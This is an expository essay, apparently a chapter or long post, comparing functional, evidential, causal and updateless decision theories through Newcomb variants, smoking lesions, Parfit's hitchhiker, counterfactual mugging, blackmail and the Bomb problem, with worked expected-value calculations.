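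Several commenters on the essay see nothing wrong with the result. They reason that an Englishwoman who takes one box against the nationality predictor doesn't become Scottish, so she loses $1,000 for nothing. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who was drawn to one-boxing by the high average winnings of one-boxers, since those are the same in all four versions.

MacAskill also lists a predictor who knows how the woman has acted in the past, but FDT's advice in such a case depends on the details. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz imagines that she has swallowed a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter tells her that she took the same pill yesterday, heard the same explanation and faced the same two boxes. He has filled today's opaque box only if she left the transparent one behind yesterday. He has no theory of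 how she thinks, but yesterday's choice came from the same decision function with practically the same input. Her self from yesterday is in effect her twin, so FDT should recommend taking only the opaque box.

### A small change in the mechanism

Suppose a clerk replaces the sensor. He recognises the smell, infers that the woman will probably take one box, and puts in the money himself. The statistics haven't changed, but someone is now making a prediction. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT will therefore switch to one-boxing, and finds it arbitrary that the choice should depend on whether the gene's influence passes through a person. The clerk might also understand only part of what he is doing, or none of it, and a defender of FDT would have to say how much understanding is enough to make him a predictor.

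In another version of MacAskill's objection, the gene's workings grow more complex in tiny steps until they are a full model of the woman's reasoning. FDT recommends taking both boxes at the start of the series and one box at the end. Some tiny physical change in between must therefore reverse the recommendation, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that any such change could matter so much.

The commenter Vaniver argues that FDT would not switch in the story about the clerk. The gene was there before she decided and doesn't depend on what her function outputs, and a clerk who only reads the gene doesn't change that. This seems right, but it doesn't help with the gradual series, which ends with a real model of her reasoning.

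The more general reply is that good advice often changes abruptly. If one hotel's price gradually rises, at some point a traveller should switch to another. Abram Demski adds in his comments that CDT's advice can also flip when a tiny physical change alters what causes what, even if all the correlations stay the same.

The hotel comparison is only partly convincing. At the price where the traveller switches, the two hotels are equally good, so it hardly matters which she picks. Let δ be the amount by which the box is more likely to be full on the supposition that the woman's function outputs "one box" than on the supposition that it outputs "both". Under FDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

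$$1{,}000{,}000\,\delta - 1{,}000$$

If dependence is all or nothing, δ jumps from 0 to 0.6 at some point in the series. One-boxing then goes from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $599,000 better because of a change nobody would notice. If dependence comes in degrees, δ rises gradually, and the advice changes at 0.001, where the two acts are worth the same. Sjölander's comparison of whole populations has the same threshold. FDT can therefore meet the objection, but only if dependence comes in degrees.

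Another commenter gets a gradual change by letting the agent be unsure which mechanism she faces. With the figures above, she should take one box if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 600 chance that a simulator, rather than the gene, filled the box. This approach doesn't work for an agent who knows exactly where in the series she is.

Demski suggests how dependence might come in degrees even for the nationality predictor. Suppose the woman and 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it is part of the reason they take both boxes. If she had decided on one box, perhaps they would have too. He thinks a shift of 10% might be too small to change the forecast.

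That depends on how the predictor uses his figures. If he predicts whatever the majority does, a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of Scots who take one box doesn't change his prediction, while a rise from 45% to 55% changes it for all of them. But if he fills the box with a probability equal to that share, either rise makes δ 0.1, and one-boxing is better by $99,000. In that case she should take one box as long as more than one Scot in a thousand would have switched with her. So if dependence comes in degrees, FDT will often agree with EDT when the predictor relies on statistics, and MacAskill's complaint that FDT nearly always two-boxes is much weaker. But FDT's advice then depends on how many people in a survey reason as she does, and nobody has said how to count them.

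MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether a predictor is running the woman's algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. The two calculators carry out the same calculation if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, and different calculations if they use it as we do. The physical process doesn't settle which description is right, and he thinks the same is true of the predictor.

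One reply is that the calculators match under a simple translation, and that FDT needs nothing more. If a French simulation of her outputs "deux boîtes", we can pair that with her "two boxes" and compare the results. This works well enough for the simulator, but no such translation exists between her reasoning and a table of Scottish survey answers. Demski concedes that the problem is a big challenge for FDT. He also thinks we have other reasons to need facts about which computations are taking place, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering.

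### A predictor with nothing but statistics

Neal examines the statistician in far more detail and shows that he is realistic. A predictor could sort people into 16 categories by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Most habits differ between groups, and it would be a strange coincidence if taking one box didn't. The predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for EDT and CDT to disagree.

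Suppose 800 people are in group A, 40 of whom would take one box, and 200 are in group B, 110 of whom would take one box. If the predictor expects everyone in A to take both boxes and everyone in B to take one, he is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers. The predictor can achieve this by filling the box for everyone in B and a randomly chosen 13.9% of A, which makes him right about 77% of each. EDT then values taking one box at $770,000 and taking both at $231,000.

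Neal's predictor can't find out how each group chooses just by asking, because people may not do what they say they would. Instead, he shows them false evidence that he is, say, 70% accurate, watches what they do, and adjusts the claimed accuracy until it matches what he could actually achieve. He can then run the problem without deceiving anyone. Neal admits that there might be no accuracy above 50.05% at which the two match, but thinks this unlikely. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, which used a fictitious prediction program, a simple rule applied afterwards to the subjects' earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. That figure is probably too high, since the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people.

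The woman must not know too much about the method. If she knows that she is in group B and that everyone in B gets the million, her choice gives her no further evidence about the million, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds this flaw in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing. Their predictor, Cassandra, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty.

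If she doesn't know her category, or knows nothing that distinguishes it from the others, she should use the predictor's overall accuracy. Partial knowledge often makes only a modest difference. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and the woman knows she is in the smaller of two groups, which makes up 20% of the population, but not how either group tends to choose. Her probability that he is right about her falls to 63%, still well above the threshold. Neal thinks the biggest threat comes from private knowledge, such as an unusual argument that occurs to her while she deliberates and makes her doubt that she is typical.

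### One prediction for everyone

Neal thinks she should take both boxes against this predictor. To persuade one-boxers, he describes a simpler case, the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which everyone gets the same prediction. Suppose the participants are adults in Toronto. The predictor has found out what most of them would do, and he fills everyone's box if most would take one box and nobody's if most would take both. The woman learns that 80% would make the same choice, but not which choice it is.

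If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely and regards herself as typical, then by Bayes' rule

$$\Pr(\text{most take one} \mid \text{she takes one}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

EDT again values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. But these are the amounts people actually take home:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Most people take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
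| Most people take both | $0 | $1,000 |

In either case, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than their one-boxing neighbours. Neal concludes that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument fails here, because if anyone in the city gets the million, everyone does.

He is right about a single city. But imagine many cities, half with a one-boxing majority of 80% and half with a two-boxing majority of the same size. Four-fifths of one-boxers live in the rich cities, so one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. A defender of EDT can make the argument from riches about this larger group, and the dispute is again about which people to compare. Still, two-boxing looks more attractive here than in the original problem, because it is easy to see that one woman's choice won't change what most of Toronto does. FDT would recommend one-boxing only if enough people in the city reason as she does to determine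 the majority's choice.

### From smoking to both boxes

Neal uses the impersonal problem as one step in a longer argument. He starts with the ordinary smoking lesion, where nearly everyone says the woman should smoke. He then considers his version in which the lesion affects people's decision rules, followed by the impersonal problem and finally the statistician. In each case, he says, the otherwise better option is bad news only because she is uncertain about a common cause of her choice and the bad outcome. He argues that if this is no reason to give up cigarettes, it is no reason to give up $1,000 either.

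The common causes behind a statistician's successful predictions are much harder to picture than a lesion. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, food and the books they have read. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and the woman doesn't know which. If she knew every link between her own choice and the data the predictor used, Neal thinks it would be clear that she should take both boxes. Since that holds for any set of links, she should do the same without knowing them. He suspects that people one-box partly because they can't imagine all these possibilities, and slip into what Shafir and Tversky call quasi-magical thinking.

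Pollock made a similar argument in 2010, using a predictor who relies on a single gene. The woman can pay $500 to find out which variant she has. Once she knows, she will take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock thinks she should save the $500 and take both now. Neal reports Ahmed's reply that she faces a different problem after the test, because her choice is no longer a sign of what is in the box. Anyone who assumes that this change makes no difference to what she should do is assuming that EDT is false.

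Neal replies that in his version of the lesion case, EDT would have her pay a small sum to be tested for the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which he considers clearly irrational. He seems to be wrong about EDT. On the earlier figures for the lesion, being tested and then smoking is worth about $501,000, assuming that asking for the test is no evidence about the lesion. Refraining without a test is worth $794,000, so EDT would have her avoid the test even if it were free. That is hardly more attractive, but followers of EDT already accept the same thing in Newcomb's problem, where they would pay not to see inside the box.

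### If she might be the simulation

If the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, Neal recommends taking one box, because the woman might herself be a simulation run by the predictor. He doubts that statistics could be that accurate, since some people's choices depend on whether they happen to remember a particular thing, or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. He takes the simulation to be conscious because he assumes functionalism, the view that anything that functions like a mind is conscious, whatever it is made of.

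Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the real woman or the simulation. If she is the real woman, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, deciding on one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

This assumes that she would care about the real woman's winnings even if she were the simulation. If she wouldn't, CDT recommends taking both boxes as usual. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who is never sure which of the two she is.

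One-boxing is better under CDT whenever her credence that she is the simulation exceeds about 0.1%. She therefore doesn't have to be convinced of functionalism, and only needs to think there is somewhat more than a 0.2% chance that the simulation is conscious. Schwarz's memory pill has a similar effect without a computer. If she heard the same story on both days, today might be the day whose choice fills tomorrow's box. Schwarz puts $10 in the transparent box and up to $1,000 in the other, and the money goes to her favourite charity. CDT then recommends taking one box if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that this is the earlier day.

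Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a person this well, partly because quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. A program on an ordinary digital computer is easy to copy exactly, but he regards its choice as a different problem and isn't sure whether running it twice would produce two conscious beings or one. This limits how much his argument can replace FDT, which was designed with such programs in mind.

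His position also has a jump like the one MacAskill finds in FDT. If the woman knew that the simulation was not conscious, Neal would treat it like a statistical prediction and advise her to take both boxes. So if the simulations became more detailed but no more accurate, his advice would change at some point. He can smooth out the change by letting her credence that the simulation is conscious rise gradually, much as a follower of FDT can let dependence come in degrees. The two theories then disagree mainly about the psychologist, who models her reasoning without creating another mind.

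### If only the correlation matters

A defender of EDT can run Neal's argument in the opposite direction. The defender starts with the simulator, where even Neal takes one box, then replaces the simulator with the psychologist, then the statistician, then the gene. The payoffs and the 80% and 20% figures stay the same, and at each stage nothing the woman knows about herself screens off the correlation. Taking one box therefore always gives her the same prospect of a million. If she was right to take one box at the start, it is hard to see why she should stop because the correlation has a different source. Neal will object at the first replacement, since her choice can no longer cause the box to be full.

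The ordinary lesion case falls outside this series because the woman's craving already gives her most of the evidence that smoking would. If the lesion instead acts on decision rules, the case belongs in the series, and the argument implies that she should refrain. Neal asks how anyone who accepts that implication can explain why smoking seems so obviously right in the ordinary case. The evidentialist has to answer with the tickle defence.

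The disagreement comes down to three claims:

- She should take one box if a reliable predictor has modelled her reasoning.
- She should smoke even if nothing she notices in herself screens off the correlation with the lesion.
- If her act has no effect on the background facts in either of two cases, and the payoffs and conditional probabilities are the same, she should choose the same way in both.

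We can give the predictor and lesion cases the same probabilities, so three claims can't all be true: that we should one-box, that we should smoke, and that cases with the same probabilities call for the same choice. Followers of CDT, including Neal, reject one-boxing against the psychologist. Followers of EDT reject smoking when the correlation isn't screened off. Followers of FDT accept both one-boxing and smoking, and reject the third claim.

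EDT implies that the mechanism is irrelevant because it ranks acts by conditional probabilities alone. Since the claim rests on EDT, it gives a follower of FDT little reason to concede by itself. MacAskill's series is a stronger challenge to FDT because it doesn't presuppose EDT, and MacAskill himself prefers a form of CDT. The series only requires a follower of FDT to explain why one tiny change should matter so much, which they can't properly do without a measure of how far a forecast depends on a decision.

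## Updateless decision theory

The dispute over predictors and lesions is about what an agent should suppose when she imagines choosing differently. She must also settle when to take account of what she has observed. On the usual view, she updates her beliefs on all her observations and then picks the act that is best by those beliefs. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she picks a policy, a plan that assigns an act to each observation she might make. She picks the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior beliefs and follows it whatever she then observes. This sometimes requires her to choose an act that she knows will leave her worse off.

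### Dai's proposal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. He asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that receives a string X of memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. He treats the universe as a larger program that calls S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. Choosing an output for X determines what S returns every time it is called with X, including when a predictor runs S to see what it will do.

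S doesn't know which program the universe is, so it works with a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output Y, it estimates the probability P<sub>Y</sub>(E) of every combination E of histories for those programs. It then returns the output with the highest value of

$$\sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

Dai leaves the estimates to what he calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and admits that nobody knows how to build one. FDT has the same problem, because it needs logical counterfactuals and nobody knows how to construct them.

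In this calculation, X only identifies which output S is choosing. S never uses X to rule out universes. But if a universe never calls S with input X and doesn't otherwise depend on S's answer to X, the choice makes no difference there, and S can ignore that universe. In ordinary problems, this has the same effect as updating. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S states a probability for red, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the colour drawn. After one red ball, the answer with the best average score over all possible orders is 4/9, which is also what Bayes' rule gives.

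Under UDT, people can therefore still act on what they learn. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but found that she prefers hummus after tasting both. He objects that if she judged by her prior, she would choose avocado. Abram Demski replies in the comments that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer.

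Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time, which can go wrong when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose experimenters copy an agent, show one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and pay each of them $10 if they pick different letters, A or B. If the copy that sees 1 considers only what to answer to 1, it has no reason to prefer either letter, and both copies may pick A. Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as

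$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E) \qquad\qquad f^*=\arg\max_f\, EU(f)$$

where f is a policy and M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f. On observing X, she performs f\*(X). The policy "A if I see 1, B if I see 2" earns both copies their $10. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to define FDT over policies, though their paper uses single acts because its examples don't need more.

In a 2010 paper on agents who can bind themselves in advance, the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a similar idea, cohesive decision theory. Under this theory, a woman should act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, judging by her earliest beliefs. It can differ from Dai's theory on whether she should cooperate with her twin. On a causal reading of Meacham's theory, she may defect if they grew up apart, because binding herself early in life wouldn't have caused the twin to cooperate.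 Under Dai's theory she cooperates, because both twins carry out the same computation.

### Updating is a separate question from supposing

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a post from 2010, argues that the simple lesson of Dai's proposal, which can be separated from the rest of the theory, is to choose first and update afterwards. This lesson leaves open how to calculate M(f, E), and here EDT and CDT disagree again. EDT would suggest using the probability of E conditional on the agent having policy f, while CDT would suggest using the probability that adopting f would cause E. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory compared outputs of a computation, as FDT does, but it updated on observations first, so it was not updateless in either sense.

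EDT gives different advice when an agent applies it to policies instead of acts. In XOR blackmail, the woman's policy is not evidence about termites in her house until the letter arrives. If she compares policies before then, refusing is better by an expected $1,000 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of termites, so she refuses even though she has used only conditional probabilities. The ordinary follower of EDT pays because she first updates on the letter and then treats her act as evidence about termites. Updating alone would not make her pay, since a follower of CDT also updates on the letter and still refuses.

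Choosing policies helps EDT in other cases too. In Torture, before the first light, John's chance of being tortured is 50% whatever his policy, so he keeps his dollar. In Conitzer's Dutch book, Beauty can work out on Sunday that accepting the later bet in every white or black room loses her 3 on average, so she decides to refuse it and avoids the sure loss.

Whether EDT applied to policies lets a woman smoke in the smoking lesion problem depends on how the lesion works. If the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them an urge, her policy about urges is no evidence of whether she has it, so she can smoke. In Neal's story, the lesion influences which decision rule people follow, and therefore which policy they have. A policy of smoking is then evidence of the lesion even before she has observed anything, so she refrains. To get her to smoke in this case, a defender of UDT must also change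 how the woman works out what follows from having a different policy.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. She values her life at the equivalent of $1,000,000.

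Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing. CDT and EDT both tell her to keep the money. If she knows in the desert that she will keep it, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. The policies have these values:

$$EU(\text{pay}) = 0.99 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990$$

$$EU(\text{don't pay}) = 0.99 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -990{,}000$$

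Under UDT she pays. She would pay even if the driver's predictions were only slightly better than chance, because paying is the better policy whenever his accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

Many people agree that she should pay, but their reasons may be moral, since otherwise she would be cheating someone who saved her life. A causal theorist can also say that it is good to be the kind of person who pays, without saying that paying is rational. MacAskill recommends a version of this view in which CDT evaluates characters and acts separately, so a rational person may have a disposition that leads her to act irrationally. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange for the correct theory of rationality to advise people to stop following it. CDT gives that advice for future problems of this kind, if the agent can change how she decides. They report that Burgess and Joyce, both causal decision theorists,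 accept that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another.

### Transparent Newcomb

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure without the moral overtones. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one if it expects the woman to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that both are full. If it is right 99% of the time about what she would do on seeing this, her four policies have these average returns:

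| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $10,010 |

Under UDT, she leaves the $1,000 behind if she sees the million but takes it if the large box is empty. The predictor responds only to what she would do on seeing the million, so she has no reason to give up the $1,000 when the million isn't there.

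In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, a follower of EDT conditions on seeing the million before comparing her acts. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. She would take both, so she usually finds the large box empty. If she instead conditions on her policy and not on what she sees, the figures in the table apply and EDT recommends leaving the $1,000. Published models of EDT can therefore give different answers to this problem, depending on when they condition. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, construct a system of diagrams for solving decision problems by EDT, in which making an observation means restricting the model to cases that fit it. They warn that small changes to the statement of a problem can change its solution.

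Yudkowsky and Soares note that people who would pay the driver often take both transparent boxes, and suggest that the difference comes from how each story is told. They also appeal to the value of information. A follower of EDT will pay not to see inside Newcomb's opaque box, but someone who chooses policies never needs to avoid information, because she can adopt a policy of doing the same thing whatever she sees. That policy is worth as much as not looking, unless someone treats her worse for having looked.

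### Counterfactual mugging

The woman in the city is alive because she is someone who pays. In counterfactual mugging, the woman asked to pay has gained nothing from being such a person. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, five months before Dai's post. A trustworthy predictor tells a woman that he has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he expected her to pay him $100 on tails. It landed tails, and he asks for the $100.

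If he never makes a mistake, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Under UDT she hands over $100, though she knows that the coin has landed, that she will get nothing in return, and that she will never meet the predictor again. Dai used the problem as his first example, with heads and tails the other way round. He wrote the story out as a short program that runs S in one branch and a prediction of S in the other. In his version, the answer S gives in the heads branch also affects its balance in the tails branch, and both branches keep their weight of one half.

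Under both CDT and EDT, she should refuse. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an agent following either theory would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. A machine with such preferences has an incentive to rewrite its own decision rule, which the entry describes as risky.

A defender of updating can reply that the toss changed the woman's situation. Before it, she had something to gain from agreeing to pay, but now she doesn't, and she made no promise. This objection applies however accurate the predictor is. Paying is the better policy if he is right more than 50.5% of the time, but even if he were perfect, she would be paying for the benefit of a branch that she knows didn't happen. Someone who finds that absurd will reject UDT for recommending it. The policy's expected value of $4,950 won't persuade them, because they deny that the prior is still the right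 basis for the woman's choice.

### Mechanical blackmail

In mechanical blackmail, refusing to pay can do serious harm. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she expects the victim to pay. The victim receives a letter demanding the $1,000.

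Under EDT and CDT, she pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. But people who would pay are the ones who get blackmailed. If the blackmailer never errs, someone with a policy of paying loses $1,000, while someone with a policy of refusing loses nothing.

Now suppose that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. Payers still get the letter and lose $1,000. Refusers get it with probability e and lose $1,000,000 each time, so refusing is the better policy when

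$$1{,}000{,}000\,e < 1{,}000, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad e < 0.1\%$$

At Yudkowsky and Soares's error rate of 0.09%, refusers lose $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. They then say FDT recommends paying at 0.011%. That appears to be a slip, because refusers would then lose only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusers lose $1,100.

The following table compares the advice of theories that update first with that of theories that choose a policy first. It assumes accurate predictors, and the last column uses FDT's way of supposing:

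| | EDT | CDT | EDT applied to policies | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, box full | Take both | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lesion that acts on decision rules | Refrain | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |

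EDT applied to policies disagrees with UDT only in the last row. Most of UDT's new recommendations in these problems therefore come from choosing a policy before updating, and don't require logical counterfactuals.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls the advice to refuse blackmail insane. He imagines a victim who could avoid ruin by paying $1 once and who will never be in such a position again. He says she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, but admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees. With a demand this small, the blackmailer must also be far more accurate at predicting who will refuse before UDT recommends refusing. If ruin costs $1,000,000, UDT recommends refusing only if fewer than one refuser in a million gets a letter by mistake.

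Schwarz also thinks there are easier ways to discourage blackmail. A proud woman who would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than give in will refuse under CDT, because revenge is worth more to her than her reputation. He suggests that evolution may have given people such feelings for this reason. This explains how a follower of CDT could avoid being blackmailed, but only by changing what she wants, so it gives no guidance to a woman who has no interest in revenge.

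### Bomb

MacAskill's strongest counterexample to FDT also applies to UDT. A woman must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. If the simulation took Left, he put nothing in that box. He makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. He wrote her a note saying that he expected her to take Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

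She should take Right according to CDT and EDT, but Left according to FDT, even though she can see the bomb. MacAskill argues that FDT's recommendation violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who is certain of the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy this principle.

People who would take Right on seeing the bomb lose $100 nearly every time, whereas people who would take Left almost always find no bomb and pay nothing. Once in a trillion trillion times, those who would take Left burn to death. Left is still the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $100 trillion trillion to them. People accept far larger risks of death for far less than $100, for instance when they drive to a shop.

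Demski defends Left on these grounds. He argues that a theory should do well by the probabilities that define the problem, and that in this problem someone who would take Left will almost certainly never see a bomb. He compares her to a gambler who lost an excellent bet and now complains that it was foolish. But the gambler can't take back her bet, while the woman in front of the boxes hasn't yet chosen and can still save her life for $100.

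Another commenter asks what the simulated woman saw. If she saw an empty Left box, UDT gives the answer MacAskill wants. The best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The simulated woman takes Left, so the predictor leaves out the bomb, and in the one case where he is wrong, the real woman takes Right, pays $100 and lives.

If the simulation did see a bomb, the woman can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, taking Left would harm nobody and would save the real woman $100. But she might reason selfishly that if she is the simulation, nothing she does matters to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she would take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks histories of the whole world and doesn't take into account which person in them is her. The commenter thinks this is acceptable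 for a designed machine but a difficulty for people, who seem to care about themselves in this way.

Bomb is the most extreme case of a conflict that runs through the whole group. The table gives the chance that a follower of UDT will find herself in the situation described, and what following her policy then costs her:

| | Chance of being in the situation | Cost of following the policy there |
|---|---|---|
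| Parfit's hitchhiker | 99% | $1,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb, box full | 99% | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | 50% | $100 |
| Mechanical blackmail, e = 0.09% | 0.09% | $999,000 |
| Bomb | 1 in a trillion trillion | Her life, less $100 |

If the woman cares only about the outcomes listed, then in every row Guaranteed Payoffs forbids the act that the policy prescribes. So anyone who thinks paying the driver is rational, and not merely decent, already rejects the principle. But they might still want a limit on how much a good policy can require of them, and UDT doesn't set one.

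*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to make this advice easier to accept. The post suggests that people who reason like Dai have been answering a different question from other decision theorists, and calls the subject "commitment theory". On this account, the woman who pays the driver does so to cooperate with her past self. The post aims to keep the same recommendations, so it still has to explain why someone in Bomb should cooperate with her past self when that means dying painfully.

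### Procreation

Schwarz's example has no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have lived. He believes his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, there is a good chance he wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends that he have children, even though he is sure they would make him miserable.

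Schwarz gives no numbers, but suppose the man values life without children at 100, life with them at 10, and never existing at 0. Let c be the chance that his father would have stayed childless if FDT had recommended childlessness. Having children has an expected value of 10, and not having them has an expected value of 100 × (1 − c), so FDT recommends having children if c is above 90%.

Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives here than followers of CDT. That is true of the sons who exist, but if each family passed its decision theory from father to son, a father who followed CDT would have had no children, so there would be no son whose life could be compared. A defender of FDT can say that the man resembles the hitchhiker, with his father in place of the driver. Both accept a loss in return for something they wouldn't have if people who reason as they do refused to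 accept that loss.

The comparison is imperfect because the driver looked at the hitchhiker and responded to what she would do, while the father had his son for his own reasons, without predicting what the son would do. As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, only the similarity of their reasoning connects the two choices. The example also requires the son to count never having existed as a loss, and to evaluate his choice from a prior under which he might not have existed. Many people care how their lives go but don't think this way, and UDT would recommend that they remain childless.

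### A prior that evidence can't correct

In ordinary statistics, people who start with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, but followers of UDT may not. Let q be the prior probability of heads in counterfactual mugging. Paying is the better policy if 10,000q > 100(1 − q), that is, if q is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

With a fair coin, everyone agrees that q is one half. But suppose the predictor says he would have given the woman $10,000 if the Earth had two moons, provided he expected her to pay him $100 if it had one. She can see only one moon. Under UDT, her choice depends on the probability her prior gave to two moons, before she learned anything about the sky. If that probability was 2%, she should pay, and if it was 0.5%, she should refuse. No later observation can settle which figure is right, because her policy already covers what to do when she sees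 one moon.

Demski answers that a well-stated decision problem includes a prior. This works for textbook problems, but a real person's situation doesn't come with one, and he concedes that UDT is difficult to apply to realistic cases. Dai instead treats the weights on possible universes as part of what the agent wants, so that they measure how much she cares about what happens in each. An arbitrary prior would then be no more objectionable than an arbitrary taste. But the woman doesn't seem to be expressing a preference when she says that the Earth probably would have had one moon, and Dai has since asked where such preferences are supposed to come from.

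### Races to commit first

UDT also has a problem when two agents can predict each other. In mechanical blackmail, the victim benefits from refusing because the blackmailer considers her policy before deciding whether to start the program. Suppose the blackmailer has instead committed to starting it whatever she expects the victim to do. Refusing then costs the victim $1,000,000 and paying costs her $1,000, so the best policy against this blackmailer is to pay. A blackmailer who foresees that has a reason to commit before she thinks about her victim, and the victim has a similar reason to commit to refusing before she learns anything about the blackmailer. If both do so, the program runs and each loses $1,000,000.

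Both agents can see that whoever commits first gains, so each has an incentive to commit early, when she knows least. Refusing to update on observations doesn't solve this, because an agent can also work out what her rival will do by thinking about it.

A mixed population creates a further difficulty. Suppose 90% of people follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and they meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. The followers of UDT cooperate, because so many others reason as they do, and average $900,000. The followers of CDT defect, and average

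$$0.9 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 901{,}000$$

A follower of CDT in this population would lose $1,000 by switching to UDT. One reply is that she profits only because the others mistake her for one of themselves, as an undetected cheat does in any honest group. The reply is fair, but it means followers of UDT can't claim to do best in every population.

### Dai's doubts and partial updatelessness

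UDT at first seemed to solve several problems, including Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and puzzles about copies and memory loss. By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that it was on the right track. He thought its main lesson might be that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. His list of unsolved problems included selfish values, where the prior comes from, mixed populations and races to commit. He added that UDT assumes an agent who can read her own source code and work out who else is running it, which people can't do.

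Some proposals keep part of the theory by limiting what an agent refuses to update on. In the simplest, she chooses policies using the beliefs she has when she adopts the theory. A follower of CDT who could rewrite her own decision rule would do roughly this. If she changed her rule on Monday, she would take one box if the predictor examined her on Tuesday, but both if he had examined her on Sunday. She would also pay in a counterfactual mugging only if the coin was tossed after Monday. The proposal avoids the question about the moons, since she already knew on Monday that there was one moon. It would also let a woman who first hears of UDT while looking at the bomb take Right. But what an agent should do then depends on when she adopted the theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory with this feature reveals its own faults without correcting them.

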